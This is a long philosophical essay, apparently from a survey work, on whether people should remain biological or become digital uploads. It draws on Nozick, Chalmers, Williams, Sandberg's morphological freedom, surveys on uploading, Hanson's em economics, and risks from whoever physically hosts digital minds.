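Nozick's experience machine counts against some versions of digital paradise, including Shulman and Bostrom's idea of using virtual reality to satisfy desires for love and achievement with few resources. Someone who loves a simulated partner with no mind is in much the same position as someone in Nozick's machine. A real partner would be another person, who also needs hardware and whose wishes may conflict with the lover's. Achievement raises a similar problem, because designers can't guarantee everyone success in an open competition. Digital people who want real love and achievement would therefore have to give up some of the efficiency and control that made digital life attractive.

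### Whether a virtual world is real enough

David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that people could live fully meaningful lives in virtual worlds, even if they never used a robot. On his account, a virtual chair is a pattern of data in a computer. The pattern exists, has effects and doesn't depend on anyone's believing in it, so the chair is neither an illusion nor a fiction, and a user who understands this isn't mistaken about the chair.

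Chalmers accepts that some virtual things, such as virtual kittens, are not genuine things of their kind. But he thinks a virtual conversation is a real conversation, and that two people who know each other only through avatars can be friends. People in a shared virtual world make their own choices and affect one another, so he thinks Nozick's first two complaints don't apply to it. Nozick also complains that people made the virtual world, and Chalmers replies that people also made cities, where many live good lives.

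In 2019, Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman replied to an earlier version of this view, arguing that virtual objects are more like props in a game of make-believe. The data behind a virtual chair are real, but the chair is fictional. This alone doesn't seem to make virtual lives worse, since two people who play a game together are really playing it together.

A better reply is that many things people care about are more like kittens than like conversations. A botanist might devote her life to alpine plants because she wants to understand organisms that evolved without anyone's help. A virtual meadow could show her only what its designers put into it and whatever followed from their rules. The comparison with cities doesn't help here, because nobody designed the rock under a city and no mayor can suspend gravity, whereas the operator of a virtual world could remove any obstacle she meets there.

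This is a good reason not to confine everyone to virtual worlds, but it isn't much of a reason to stay biological. A digital botanist with a robot body could go to the Alps, stay there all winter, and perhaps see colours that no human can. Contact with the natural world requires sensors and some way to act, neither of which has to involve neurons.

### Bodies that need looking after

Another possible reason to keep a biological body is that it makes us need care. Everyone starts out helpless, most of us are ill or injured at some point, and many of us end up frail. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre complains that moral philosophers have usually written as though people were always healthy adults. He argues that we learn to reason, and to care about other people's good, from people who look after us without knowing what they will get back. Later we look after others,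 who may not be the same people. On this view, a creature that never needed care would have trouble learning to give it.

Ostiz Blanco (2020), in *¿Es realmente accesorio el cuerpo?*, distinguishes remembering that you learned to ride a bicycle from being able to ride one. He doubts that anyone could transfer the ability to a computer without the nerves, muscles and bones that go with it. He also asks whether a person would feel the same emotions in someone else's body. A digital person with one stable body, simulated or robotic, might keep most of these skills and feelings, but might keep fewer if they often switched bodies, one of the pleasures Karnofsky describes.

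An obvious objection is that the kindness polio patients received from nurses is no reason to want the disease back. Vaccines removed a great deal of dependence without making families cold. Digital people would also have needs, since they would depend on electricity, repairs and a trustworthy host. If the host failed them, they would be more helpless than most hospital patients. Shiller's reply about struggle, that designers can include as much of it as they like, also applies to need.

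That reply overlooks two problems. Someone who can switch off her hunger whenever she likes goes hungry by choice, so nobody has to feed her. Mutual care is also harder to design than need. Parents who feed a baby were once babies themselves, and they may one day need their child's help. A digital person might instead be hosted by a company that needs nothing from her except rent.

MacIntyre's argument is most convincing about childhood. In a digital society, an employer who wanted ten more workers could copy one trained adult ten times, and nobody would have to bring them up. Couples could still choose to raise children slowly, but the society would have to protect childhood and family against a much cheaper way of making people. Biological societies have never faced that choice, because every human adult has to start as a baby. Someone who expects copying to replace child-rearing therefore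 has a reason to prefer biological future people, even if a digital childhood would be just as good.

### Whether a life needs to end

Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" discusses a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos has used an elixir to stay 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored and cold, so she refuses to take it again and dies. Williams argues that her boredom was more than bad luck.

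His argument depends on what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a book or to see one's children do well is a desire of this kind. Wanting food or a comfortable bed usually isn't, because most people want these only on the assumption that they will be alive. An immortal with a fixed character would eventually have done everything that could matter to someone with that character, and her categorical desires would run out. She could avoid this by changing so much that she acquired new ones. But then the person enjoying the distant future would have interests that mean nothing to her now, and she would have little reason to look forward to that person's life.

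John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures don't run out. Good meals, music and company can please us again after a suitable gap, though finishing a book for the first time can't be repeated. People also often look forward to a future without knowing what they will care about in it. A woman of fifty can be glad that she will probably be alive at seventy, even if she suspects her interests will change. Digital people could go further and delete memories to make old pleasures fresh, though deleting enough of them would again raise Williams's worry about becoming a stranger.

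Even if Williams is right, his argument is about the length of a life and not its substrate, so a rejuvenated woman would face the same boredom as an uploaded one. If the uploaded woman ran at a hundred times normal speed, she might face it sooner, because she would live through Makropulos's three centuries in three calendar years. Williams's argument is also hard to combine with de Grey's, because nobody can consistently defend the biological body both on the grounds that ageing and death give life its shape and on the grounds that medicine will get rid of ageing. Williams himself could welcome a few extra centuries, since he thought death is usually an evil and often comes too early.

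Substrate affects how easily someone can choose to die. Makropulos only had to refuse the elixir. A digital person might delete herself, but a host with a backup could restart her. People seem to care about having that choice. In early 2025 a blogger paid a polling company to ask Americans whether they would live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds when they got bored. According to nablatheta's *My hobby*, 66 per cent said yes and 14 per cent said no. YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?* reports a March 2021 survey of 2,164 people that asked a similar question without that assurance. In that survey, 41 per cent of Britons said yes and 42 per cent said no.

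The exit may not explain the whole difference, since the polls covered different countries and also differed in other wording, which clearly matters a lot. YouGov's *One in six Britons want to live forever* (2018) put the figure for Britain at only 17 per cent in a poll that also let people choose a long but limited life. Philosophers are as divided as the British public. In the survey that Bourget and Chalmers describe, 44.9 per cent would choose immortality and 41.3 per cent would not.

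### What people say they want

Few surveys ask about uploading directly. TechRadar's *‘Our mind isn’t a dataset’* reports on a commercial survey of 3,000 people by the company EduBrain, in which a third of millennials, a quarter of Generation Z and a tenth of Generation X said they want to preserve themselves using AI. The results are probably weak evidence about attitudes to uploading, because the services now on sale are only chatbots.

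People who work on preserving the dead are more open to real uploading. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of them in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, and 16 at least leaned towards thinking that an emulation of their brain would be a genuine revival. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the 16 want to be revived this way. People who expect to survive as software also have more reason to worry about who will control the operating system they run on.

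Americans are warier of methods that involve dying first. Only 27 per cent of those polled favoured being preserved after death, even if doctors could revive them a few decades later to live forever, and 46 per cent were opposed. Since 66 per cent would live forever in good health, many people seem to want a longer life but dislike this way of getting it, which is encouraging for supporters of rejuvenation.

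The most detailed study is "Afterlives", reported in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024), which ran from February 2023 to February 2024. The 128 participants, recruited through an online research platform, visited a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads. Nathan, from the television comedy *Upload*, lives as an avatar in a luxurious virtual world. Simon, from the video game *Soma*, wakes up in a physical body in an underwater base after a disaster has ruined the Earth's surface. Participants watched clips and answered questions along the way, which took 71 minutes on average.

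Just over half of respondents said they would want a physical body after uploading. Many others said it would depend on the body, and living as an avatar was the least popular option. Most did not want a robot body, and Thornton and colleagues suggest that designers consider organic or hybrid ones. If their own bodies were dying, 38 per cent said they would upload. Most were troubled by the idea of no longer being strictly human, but most also thought life as an upload would be worth living.

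These answers support having a physical body more than having a biological one. Participants were choosing a form of life after uploading, so even those who wanted a body were picturing a digital mind inside it. The wish for a body may also not be very strong. When participants ranked their three greatest worries, having no physical body scored 36 points, compared with 95 for mental abuse or torture and 71 for loss of meaning. The greatest attraction, by a wide margin, was being there for loved ones after death.

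On length of life, 41 per cent preferred a fixed extension that they could choose, and over a third preferred immortality. Some of those who chose the extension shared Williams's worry about boredom, though they may never have read him. Some feared loneliness, and one compared immortality to serving a life sentence.

In a 2020 study of 82 people, just over a quarter were willing to upload. Thornton and colleagues take the rise to 38 per cent as a sign of growing acceptance, but their sample was small, so the rise could be due to chance. The hour of clips about uploads could also explain it, and without a control group nobody can tell how much the clips influenced the answers.

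Richer people seem more willing to upload their minds. *Wealthy Americans will go to the extreme to live longer* (Mikhail, 2023) reports a survey of more than 3,000 Americans, run in partnership with a venture capital firm. In households with incomes above $250,000, 41 per cent said they would download their brain onto a computer to live forever, compared with 19 per cent in households with incomes below $50,000. The gap was about the same for taking risky medicines and editing their future children's genes, so richer respondents may have been keener on drastic technology of any kind.

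In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues asked 1,007 people to read about a scientist who uploads himself and to judge his decision morally on a scale from 1 to 7. Average approval was 4.58 among people who didn't believe in an afterlife and 3.91 among those who did. People who felt strongly that their lives mattered also tended to approve less, but the correlation was weak (−0.19). This is limited evidence that a meaningful life leaves little need for uploading, also because participants judged someone else's upload and weren't asked whether they wanted their own.

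All these respondents have lived only in biological bodies, which limits what they can tell us about people not yet born. De Brigard's students often preferred to stay in the machine once they imagined having always lived there. A woman who grew up digital might be just as reluctant to move into a body that gets arthritis. Her contentment would not prove much either, since her designers might have chosen it for her. One respondent to the survey by McKenzie and colleagues similarly argued that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would by definition remain enthusiastic.

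The surveys are better evidence of what people alive now would lose if somebody pushed them into a form they didn't want. They may also be useful to prospective parents, because the concerns that mattered most in the Afterlives study, such as loved ones, abuse and purpose, would matter to a child, whether biological or digital. The best judges of which form is better would be people who had lived in both and could return to either, but nobody can do that yet.

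## The case that each person should decide

Since people want different things, one response is to let each person choose. The philosopher Max More named this idea morphological freedom in the early 1990s. In a glossary he posted to a mailing list, More (2001) defines it as the ability to alter bodily form at will, and lists surgery, genetic engineering and uploading among the means. He dates the definition to April 1992, although his Humanity+ essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* cites a text from 1993.

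More's definition describes an ability rather than a right, so it leaves open whether anyone may stop a person from becoming digital or push her into it. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 study of emulation with Bostrom, tried to settle both questions.

### From life and liberty to a right to change one's body

Sandberg (2001), in *Morphological Freedom*, starts with a right to life and a right to seek happiness. The right to life means that others may not prevent someone from surviving, but it would protect little worth having without the right to seek happiness. Both rights require freedom. People must be able to act to survive, and they need room to try different approaches to happiness because they disagree about what it is and how to get it. Freedom in turn requires a right to one's own body, because anyone who can threaten a person's body can make that person obey, which makes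 their other rights worthless.

The last step combines freedom with the right to one's body. If someone's happiness depends on changing her body, whether by dyeing her hair or changing her sex, others may not stop her. Sandberg reaches the same conclusion from freedom of thought, which implies freedom of brain activity. People who forbid a change to someone's brain therefore also keep her from thoughts she could otherwise have had.

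The result is a negative right. If a man wants green skin, other people may not stop him, but they don't have to help him, and they may not force a change on him either. Sandberg imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, including those who have built their lives and self-image around the bodies they have. A right to refuse changes as well as make them would protect these people. Sandberg expects this right to last because people who want new treatments and people who want to be left alone would defend the same law.

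He also argues that individuals make mistakes as often as governments do, but that a government's mistake affects everyone under it. If uploading turns out to kill people, a society that let individuals choose would lose only those who tried it, whereas one that uploaded everybody would lose its entire population.

The derivation is weakest when applied to uploading. A person who dyes her hair is still there afterwards, but present methods of scanning would destroy the body that the right protects. If the woman survives, she has exchanged one body for another, which Sandberg's reasoning plausibly covers, but if she doesn't, she has only used her freedom to end her life. A biological person has a body without having to buy or rent one, whereas the nearest thing a digital person has to a body is a computer, which may belong to someone else. Sandberg derives a right to property in the same way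 as the right to one's body, and doesn't say which should take priority when the computer a digital person runs on is someone else's property.

### Three grounds for the right

Many people would accept Sandberg's conclusion without accepting his premises. In *Is enhancement worthy of being a right?* (2008), the philosopher Patrick Hopkins distinguishes three ways to defend a right to enhance oneself. Such a right might protect our autonomy, serve our interests or help us fulfil our natural ends as human beings.

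The argument from autonomy supports the widest right. If what matters is that a person chooses freely and harms nobody else, she may choose a new substrate just as she may choose a tattoo, even if the choice is unwise. Hopkins considers this the weakest defence, since it would equally protect someone who wanted to impair herself or stay drunk all the time, and so gives no reason to value enhancement. He contrasts it with older accounts on which autonomy means governing oneself by reason. In a later blog post, *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0*, Sandberg notes that these older accounts limit people's freedom to undermine their own autonomy. John Stuart Mill, for instance, denied that liberty includes the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. Uploading oneself to a host who can rewrite one's desires comes close to that, so an account like Mill's might permit uploading only to hardware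 that the person controls, or on terms that the host can't change.

Hopkins prefers to appeal to interests, meaning whatever people need for a life worth having, such as health, bodily integrity, friendship and knowledge. This argument supports uploading only if uploading works. An emulation without consciousness would have no health or friendships to enjoy, so a woman who replaced herself with one would have served none of her interests. Sandberg adds that interests do not easily justify changes that give people wholly new abilities, such as the magnet one man implanted to sense magnetic fields. Some of what Karnofsky finds attractive about digital life, such as inhabiting other bodies, is hard to justify for the same reason.

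For defenders of natural ends, whether uploading is acceptable depends on what human nature is. The New Atlantis' *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law* starts from the claim that human persons are human animals, bodily organisms of our species. If so, medicine can improve a person, but uploading ends her existence, even if the software runs well. Hopkins reads the tradition more permissively. He argues that it is natural for humans to seek longer life and more knowledge, and that Boethius and Thomas Aquinas both thought our present bodies could not give us all the happiness we are capable of. But Aquinas also expected people to get their bodies back after death, so his view only partly supports uploading.

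Arguments from autonomy support a right to become digital. Arguments from interests support it if the transfer works, and arguments from natural ends may not support it at all. All three support a right to refuse, so the right to stay biological is more secure than the right to become digital. Someone who thinks uploading is a form of suicide can still defend the right to stay biological.

People who became digital would also need the right to choose their form, in case they wanted to change again. Sandberg holds that a moral agent has rights whatever it is made of. Zoltan Istvan, a candidate in the 2016 US presidential election, took a similar view in the Transhumanist Bill of Rights, which he brought to the US Capitol in December 2015. The bill's article on morphological freedom covers sentient AIs as well as humans. The sociologist Steve Fuller reprints the bill in *Morphological Freedom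 and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism* (2016).

### People who cannot choose their first form

Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults. He sets aside "pre-persons" and other hard cases, arguing that every ethical system has messy borderlands. That is a fair defence when the subject is gene therapy for adults. But most of the people whose form is in question here do not exist yet, so his argument leaves them out.

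Children can't choose the form in which they start life, so someone has to choose for them. Once digital children are possible, even a couple who have a baby in the ordinary way will have picked a form. A liberal can reply that parents already determine a child's genes, country and first language, and that few people want the state to take over. Parents would choose the form their child starts with, and the child could later decide whether to switch. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off choices that a child could later make for herself. A right to switch would satisfy this principle if switching worked in both directions.

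At present no one can convert a person in either direction, and going from digital to biological looks harder. Researchers know which steps would make a biological person digital. To go the other way, someone would have to grow a living brain with tens of billions of neurons and tune each connection to the particular cells it joins, because connection strengths don't carry over from one brain to another. A digital descendant could have a robot body, but she might never have a living brain, because her mind never came from a human brain and may not fit in one, especially if her designers gave her a much larger memory.

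A biological start therefore seems to keep more options open, which is a reason to make it the default. But this assumes that people can survive the transfer to software. If they can't, both children are stuck with the form their parents picked. A biological child may also die in an accident before she is old enough to choose, while a digital child with backups probably won't.

A working way to switch between digital and biological form is not enough if designers can build a digital child who never wants to use it. A right to switch also needs a rule that nobody may build a child to prefer the form she starts with.

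Some people would rather restrict parents' choices. Hopkins mentions a "Genetics Bill of Rights" under which everyone has a right to have been conceived and born without genetic manipulation. A similar right to start life in a biological body would run into the non-identity problem, because parents could respect a digital child's right only by never creating her.

### Choosing without knowing

Adults can consent, but they normally need to know what they are consenting to. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes a video call with Alice, a friend who has recently gone digital. Surgeons put her under anaesthetic, removed her brain and sliced it for scanning, and she woke on a mountainside without her chronic back pain. When the caller asks whether she feels conscious, she says she seems to be the same as she was.

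An accurate emulation would say it was conscious even if it felt nothing. People considering uploading could learn from earlier customers about missing memories or changes of character, but a million satisfied customers would be no better evidence of consciousness than one. With a new drug, by contrast, later patients can learn most of what they need to know from the first patients' results.

Sandberg would reply that we often can't know the value of a change without trying it, so society should protect people who experiment. People already become parents or emigrate with little idea of what it will be like. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug can also give valid consent if the doctors are honest about how much they don't know. Someone considering an upload could be in the same position.

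Whether a person would be wise to upload depends on what she has to lose. Suppose that a successful upload would give her a thousand good years, that a failed one would give her none, and that she cares only about the expected number of years. If she has six months to live, she should upload if she thinks the chance of success is above 0.05 per cent. If she has fifty years to live, the chance must be above 5 per cent. This calculation leaves out the possibility of a terrible digital life, which might be a good reason to refuse in both cases. It also leaves out the option of waiting. A healthy person can enjoy most of her fifty years, see what researchers learn in the meantime and decide near the end. Ignorance about uploading is therefore a good reason to give people time to decide, but it doesn't give much support to forbidding uploading for the dying, who are among the first to switch in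 Karnofsky's sketch.

### Copying oneself makes another person

Hopkins points out that no right gives anyone unlimited permission to harm others. Most changes to one's own body easily avoid such harm, but copying oneself may harm the copy, a second person who has to live with the decision.

In his other sketch, Karnofsky imagines a digital person with a deadline at work who orders a temporary copy of himself, half listening while the company explains the terms. He wakes in a hotel room, joins a video call, sees himself on the screen and learns that he is the copy. He protests that he wanted to make a copy, not to be one. His original asks him to write half a report, have a good dinner and go to sleep for the last time, while the original carries on with their life. He can instead do the work and then retire to a community of copies that runs very slowly, or stay on as a kind of identical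 twin. If he stays on, the two of them must sort out their jobs and relationships, and neither may make a temporary copy again.

The copy remembers agreeing to all this, but people can normally withdraw their consent, and no decent court would hold a volunteer to a promise to stop existing at midnight. Karnofsky's imaginary company seems to accept this, since it gives a reluctant copy other ways to live. Other people are also involved. Karnofsky notes that a married couple would probably have to coordinate so that their copies could retire together.

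A defender of free choice can treat copying as a kind of parenthood. People have a right to have children, but they owe those children a decent life, and the law limits what parents may do to them. Morphological freedom would then cover becoming digital, and a narrower right would cover making copies. This approach would protect the copies better than it would protect strangers, who might have to share an electorate or compete for work with a great many new people.

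### What copying would do to wages

The economist Robin Hanson has studied this competition for decades. His *If Uploads Come First* (1994) considers a world where people can be uploaded before anyone can build human-level AI. Uploads who value life even when it is hard or short would copy themselves the most and come to outnumber the rest. Wages would fall, although total wealth should rise. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, describes the resulting society of emulations, or "ems", in detail. Employers train one em for a job and copy it as often as they like, ems take over most jobs from humans, and the economy may double every few weeks.

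In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said competition would push an em's wage down to the cost of renting and running its hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose hardware costs $5,000 a year and training costs $200,000. With one trained em, an employer would have to pay $205,000 to cover both in the first year. With ten thousand copies, training comes to $20 each, and the wage can fall to a little over $5,020. A biological worker in a rich country couldn't live on that, and the wage would fall again whenever hardware got cheaper.

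Some economists are unimpressed by the book as a whole. A reviewer at Econlib (2016) who accepts emulation for the sake of argument still says the reasoning "isn't very rigorous". The wage argument is one of the book's stronger parts, because it needs little more than supply and demand. It revives Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until wages barely keep people alive. According to another Econlib article, that theory has failed for biological humans for centuries. It could hold for ems because employers can copy workers immediately.

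The argument depends on cheap hardware. On present chips, an emulation at the least detailed of the three levels in the 2008 study would need a megawatt. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that is $100 of electricity an hour, more than most workers earn. An emulation that needed one kilowatt would use ten cents' worth an hour. Hanson's scenario becomes feasible somewhere between those two costs.

Biological workers might face the same pressure even if nobody ever uploads. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if AI workers multiply faster than railways and other physical capital, each extra worker will add less to output, and human wages could crash. AI systems could have this effect without being people. In the model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, human wages rise at first, because computers do only the few jobs they are best at and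 make the remaining work more productive. Wages fall later, when computers do most jobs. People who had chosen to stay biological might therefore be doing unusually well shortly before they lost their livelihoods.

They would then have to live on what they owned. According to Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review of Hanson's book, some biological people survive on income from investments in upload companies and everyone else dies out. After a conversation with Hanson, an economist at Econlib wrote that humans would keep consuming well above subsistence, while a far larger number of machines earned only enough to subsist. Rapid growth explains how the humans with investments could do so well, though it would still leave those without any with nothing. If the economy doubled every month, a $1,000 investment that kept pace with it would be worth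 about $4 million after a year.

### When everyone else has gone digital

Becoming digital might look like the way to keep up. In the years after Alice's call in Karnofsky's sketch, digital companies offer people jobs on condition that they go digital too, so that they can work at the same speed as their colleagues. Young adults are among the first to switch, and their parents follow to stay in touch with them. Families with small children hesitate longest, because they have to go together. Eventually nearly everyone the narrator knows is digital or soon will be, and the best job offers are digital too.

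Nobody in Karnofsky's story violates anyone's morphological freedom as Sandberg defines it. Sandberg expected that in a society that values diversity, plenty of people would refuse popular technologies, and that falling prices would spread the benefits widely. A woman who refuses to own a telephone can still visit her friends, but in the story, every friend who can afford to leave makes it harder to stay, so falling prices are part of the problem.

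A person has as much right to go digital as to emigrate, and their friends have no claim on their company. Those friends may still lose them, and no policy can fully solve this, because a lost friend is harder to replace than a lost income.

The two writers also give different reasons for switching late. Karnofsky's narrator has good jobs to go to. In Hanson's economy, an ordinary accountant who uploads after everyone else must compete with many copies of the best accountants ever scanned, so she has little to gain at work. She might switch anyway because she can't afford food and a house but can afford a share of a computer. Legally, she would have chosen freely, but she could not have afforded to stay biological.

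### What would keep the choice real

People who want to refuse, or to wait, need an income that doesn't depend on their work. Fuller describes a universal basic income as a capital base for morphological freedom. It would let people try a way of living and give it up if it disappointed them, much as bankruptcy lets people escape their debts. This suits changes that people can reverse. With uploading, the income would mainly let people refuse. Paying everyone the same amount wouldn't work, because a sum that keeps a digital person in comfort might not cover a biological person's food. The payment would have to follow the price of food, housing and medicine.

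In a very rich economy this need not be a heavy burden. If output grew ten-thousand-fold, the 0.01 per cent that Shulman and Bostrom would leave to humans would equal everything the world produces today. Output that doubled every month would grow that much in a little over thirteen months. In a 1994 article, Hanson suggested that people worried about uploads should at most tax them, which would do less damage than trying to delay or segregate them.

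Biological people might have money and still be unable to buy what they need. Faster computers don't create more farmland, and a data centre owner who wanted a valley's water could outbid the people living there. Some land would therefore have to be kept off the market, perhaps in a trust so that its residents can't sell it. Digital persons might object to subsidising an expensive way of life, though it isn't obvious which form would cost more. Fuller expects simulated people to compete with living humans on cost only if many of them, perhaps a thousand, share one machine.

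The right to refuse would need more than a ban on forced uploading. Sandberg makes a similar point about his health official, who could obey a ban on compulsory cures and still denounce people who declined them as irresponsible and wasteful. If a health service offered a woman with cancer a free upload but no longer paid for surgery, she could refuse the upload, but she would then die. A serious right to refuse would stop hospitals and insurers from offering an upload as a substitute for treatment.

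It could do less about employers. If a firm's digital staff ran at a hundred times human speed, an hour's meeting with a biological colleague would last more than four days for them. The firm would then have a reason besides prejudice to turn down a biological applicant, so a guaranteed income would probably help her more than a law against discrimination.

These measures go well beyond a negative right, since they require other people to pay. Sandberg reports that disability-rights critics of his original paper made a similar demand, arguing that a right without social support is not a true right. He welcomes their ambition but worries about passing the costs on to society.

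The digital majority would also have to keep paying. Fuller points out that John Locke's version of the social contract assumed people were about equally vulnerable and equally in need of one another. Digital people who could back themselves up and copy their workers would not need biological people in that way. The reviewer in Scientific American expects them to find a way to take all the biological people's income, unless they were generous enough to provide welfare. One reply is that the same laws would protect digital people's own wealth, so they would be afraid to weaken them. But majorities have often taken land from minorities without endangering ownership of their own land. The reply is most convincing for the early years, when many digital people would still have biological parents and friends, and less so once most had only digital ancestors.

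## The case that someone must stay physically present

Digital people might not need biological people as workers, but they would need someone to keep their computers safe. Some people therefore hold that most of humanity could live as software as long as somebody trustworthy stays outside to guard the machines. Few writers seem to have defended this view at length. Its premises come mostly from works on other subjects, such as computer security and the economics of emulations. Put together, they run as follows:

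1. A digital person can live only while a computer runs her.
2. Whoever physically controls that computer can stop, copy, alter or rewind her.
3. They can do this cheaply, and nobody outside need find out.
4. So people who care about digital persons must keep physical control of the computers that run them.

### What a host could do

The rule behind the second premise is that whoever has physical access to a device may take it over. The computer-security researcher Frank Stajano (2003) calls this the Big Stick principle. Fridges, lawnmowers and calculators all work this way. He thinks the rule is realistic because someone left alone with a device can usually do anything they want to it, which makes stricter rules hard to enforce. He allows exceptions such as safes and vending machines, which have to resist people who can touch them. Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware might give a digital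 person similar protection, but her host could still cut the power.

Abusing a digital person could also be easier to hide than abusing a biological one. A kidnapper needs a locked room and food, and the victim's family will notice that she is missing. If someone steals a copy of a digital person, the original is still at home, so nobody notices. If the thief then rewinds the copy to an earlier state, the copy won't remember the abuse either. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that someone could create, imprison, mistreat and murder digital minds entirely within one computer.

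*The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* (Prisco, 2012) quotes the science fiction writer Nigel Seel, who warns that "the moment you permit your brain to be scanned you've lost control". Seel compares an upload to money in a bank, which we trust others to protect even though they sometimes fail. But an upload could be tortured for a month, and nobody could undo that the way a bank can refund stolen money.

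The cost and secrecy of the abuse depend on how much computing a person needs. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Someone living in a bedsit, like Seel's imaginary "Bed-Sit Torturer", could not afford that. The chips alone would also draw about 7 to 28 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But if a person needs only 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly one H100 would be enough, and a torturer could run it from a wall socket.

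### Lena

In the short story "Lena", by Sam Hughes, who publishes as qntm, hosts don't even need to hide. The story is written as an encyclopedia article about the first brain image of a human upload, made in 2031. According to *[Fiction] Lena (MMAcevedo)*, a forum discussion of the story, courts rule that the man who was scanned has no legal right to restrict the use of his image. Anyone may copy him, and people put the copies to work because he starts out compliant, although he is subpar in some respects. One reader asked whether ordinary people in the story think this is ethical. Another pointed to factory farming, which continues even though many people object to it.

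Physically controlling a computer protects only the copy on it. Once Acevedo's file had left the building in the story, protecting him would have meant controlling every computer able to run it, which no individual could do. The argument therefore requires either that no copy ever leaks or that some authority can enforce the law wherever copies might run.

The law would also have to protect the copies. Gizmodo's *Would It Be Evil to Build a Functional Brain Inside a Computer?* warns that without proper foresight, people might treat a successful human emulation as a non-entity. If they did, guards would protect the host's property from thieves, but the person inside would gain little.

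The story is an illustration, and its author, qntm, may not have meant it as a forecast. The online discussion *I am just a science fiction writer (2022)* links to a later post in which qntm says that "Lena" isn't about uploading. One participant adds that earlier readers had hardly discussed the story's commentary on the present.

### Conquest by replacement

Digital people would be in danger from invaders as well as from their hosts. Invaders who massacre a human population also destroy the country's output, because nobody is left to run the farms and factories. Bostrom and Shulman observe that attackers who hack or replace a digital population can leave the hardware intact and take over its output. Attackers could delete a city of digital engineers and load copies of their own engineers onto the same computers. The new engineers could also use any robots the city had.

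This gives an aggressor more reason to attack, and digital societies might also be easier to attack. One flaw in widely used software could expose millions of people at once. If attacks also became harder to trace, victims would not know whom to retaliate against, so threats of retaliation would deter fewer attackers.

Rulers who can replace their subjects also have less reason to treat them well. A commenter on Hanson's blog argues that a landlord treats a reliable tenant well partly because finding another is costly, but an employer who can copy the most productive digital worker has no need to keep any particular one. The commenter adds that farmers would treat dairy cows even worse than they do now if they could photocopy them.

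However, staying biological would not restore this protection, because invaders need a human population only while humans do the work. In an economy run by robots and AI, an army could kill every human with a virus and still keep the mines, power stations and factories running. Biological people would then be as dispensable as digital ones, although killing them would still take longer than deleting digital people. Everyone's safety would depend on who controls the weapons and machines, which is a reason for someone trustworthy to control them.

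### Politics that nobody inside can change

In the final section of Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky worries that a community of digital people could form its own government, which then turns authoritarian and repeals basic rights. The leader, who like the citizens never ages, makes himself impossible to remove by gaining access to the virtual world's source code or sending robots to alter the server. Whenever someone is about to remove him, the program blocks the action or resets the world to an earlier state.

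People outside could still end his rule by hacking, altering or destroying the server. But after a long period of space settlement, the server might be light years from anyone who cared to intervene. Karnofsky adds that the same methods could permanently protect basic rights or prevent any dictator from gaining power. Whoever sets up the environment could therefore determine its politics for a very long time.

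Hanson replies in *Overcoming Bias' Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* that Karnofsky treats the virtual world as an afterlife, cut off from the work that sustains it. In the economy Hanson describes, the emulations build and power the computers. Resetting them would be ruinously expensive, because workers restored to a state from generations ago would only know how to operate the equipment of their own time. Societies that didn't reset their workers would overtake the ones that did.

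Hanson makes an exception for a world government with no competitors, and for isolated places so easy to defend that competition hardly matters. He thinks a world government would be more likely if most emulations lived in one or a few big cities. A comment on his post, apparently by Karnofsky, adds that a ruler could reset people's minds but keep the results of their research, so each reset would lose less.

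Hanson's reply is convincing if the ruler depends on the citizens' labour and has rivals nearby. Even then, the citizens are safer because some of them maintain the machines and could refuse to help a tyrant. These workers are digital, but they have the kind of physical presence that matters, which is access to the hardware. Karnofsky's citizens are helpless because they lack that access.

### Who could hold the hardware

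The obvious candidate to stay physically present is the digital person herself. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published a proposal to protect digital people with cryptography. A reader asked why digital people would let others host them instead of keeping control of their own hardware, as biological people mostly keep physical control of their own bodies. Christiano answered that keeping control of their own hardware was "plan A."

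Christiano nevertheless guessed that most digital people would live in efficiently packed "cities", dependent on infrastructure someone else controls, so that they could talk to one another at a reasonable speed. A signal takes about ten milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre and back, which someone running a thousand times faster than a human would experience as a ten-second pause before every reply. He expected people in these cities to rely mainly on trust, as residents of ordinary cities do, rather than on elaborate cryptography. Unlike an ordinary landlord, though, whoever controls the infrastructure could return residents to an earlier state.

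Plan A could also be expensive. At about $25,000 a chip, 10,000 to 40,000 H100s would cost $250 million to $1 billion, so only the very rich could own the computer they lived on. Others might buy shares in a building but would still have to decide who held the keys. If one chip were enough, almost anyone in a rich country could afford plan A.

A robot body would help a digital person guard her own computer. According to Cold Takes, digital people could very likely learn to pilot robots, because humans can generally learn to control implants in a similar way. But Hanson says the size of body that a mind can naturally control shrinks as the mind speeds up, to about a millimetre tall at a thousand times human speed. She would therefore probably have to run at roughly human speed to use a human-sized robot. She could also lose the robot to a hacker, since copies of other minds could easily take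 over a robot body, as Bostrom and Shulman note.

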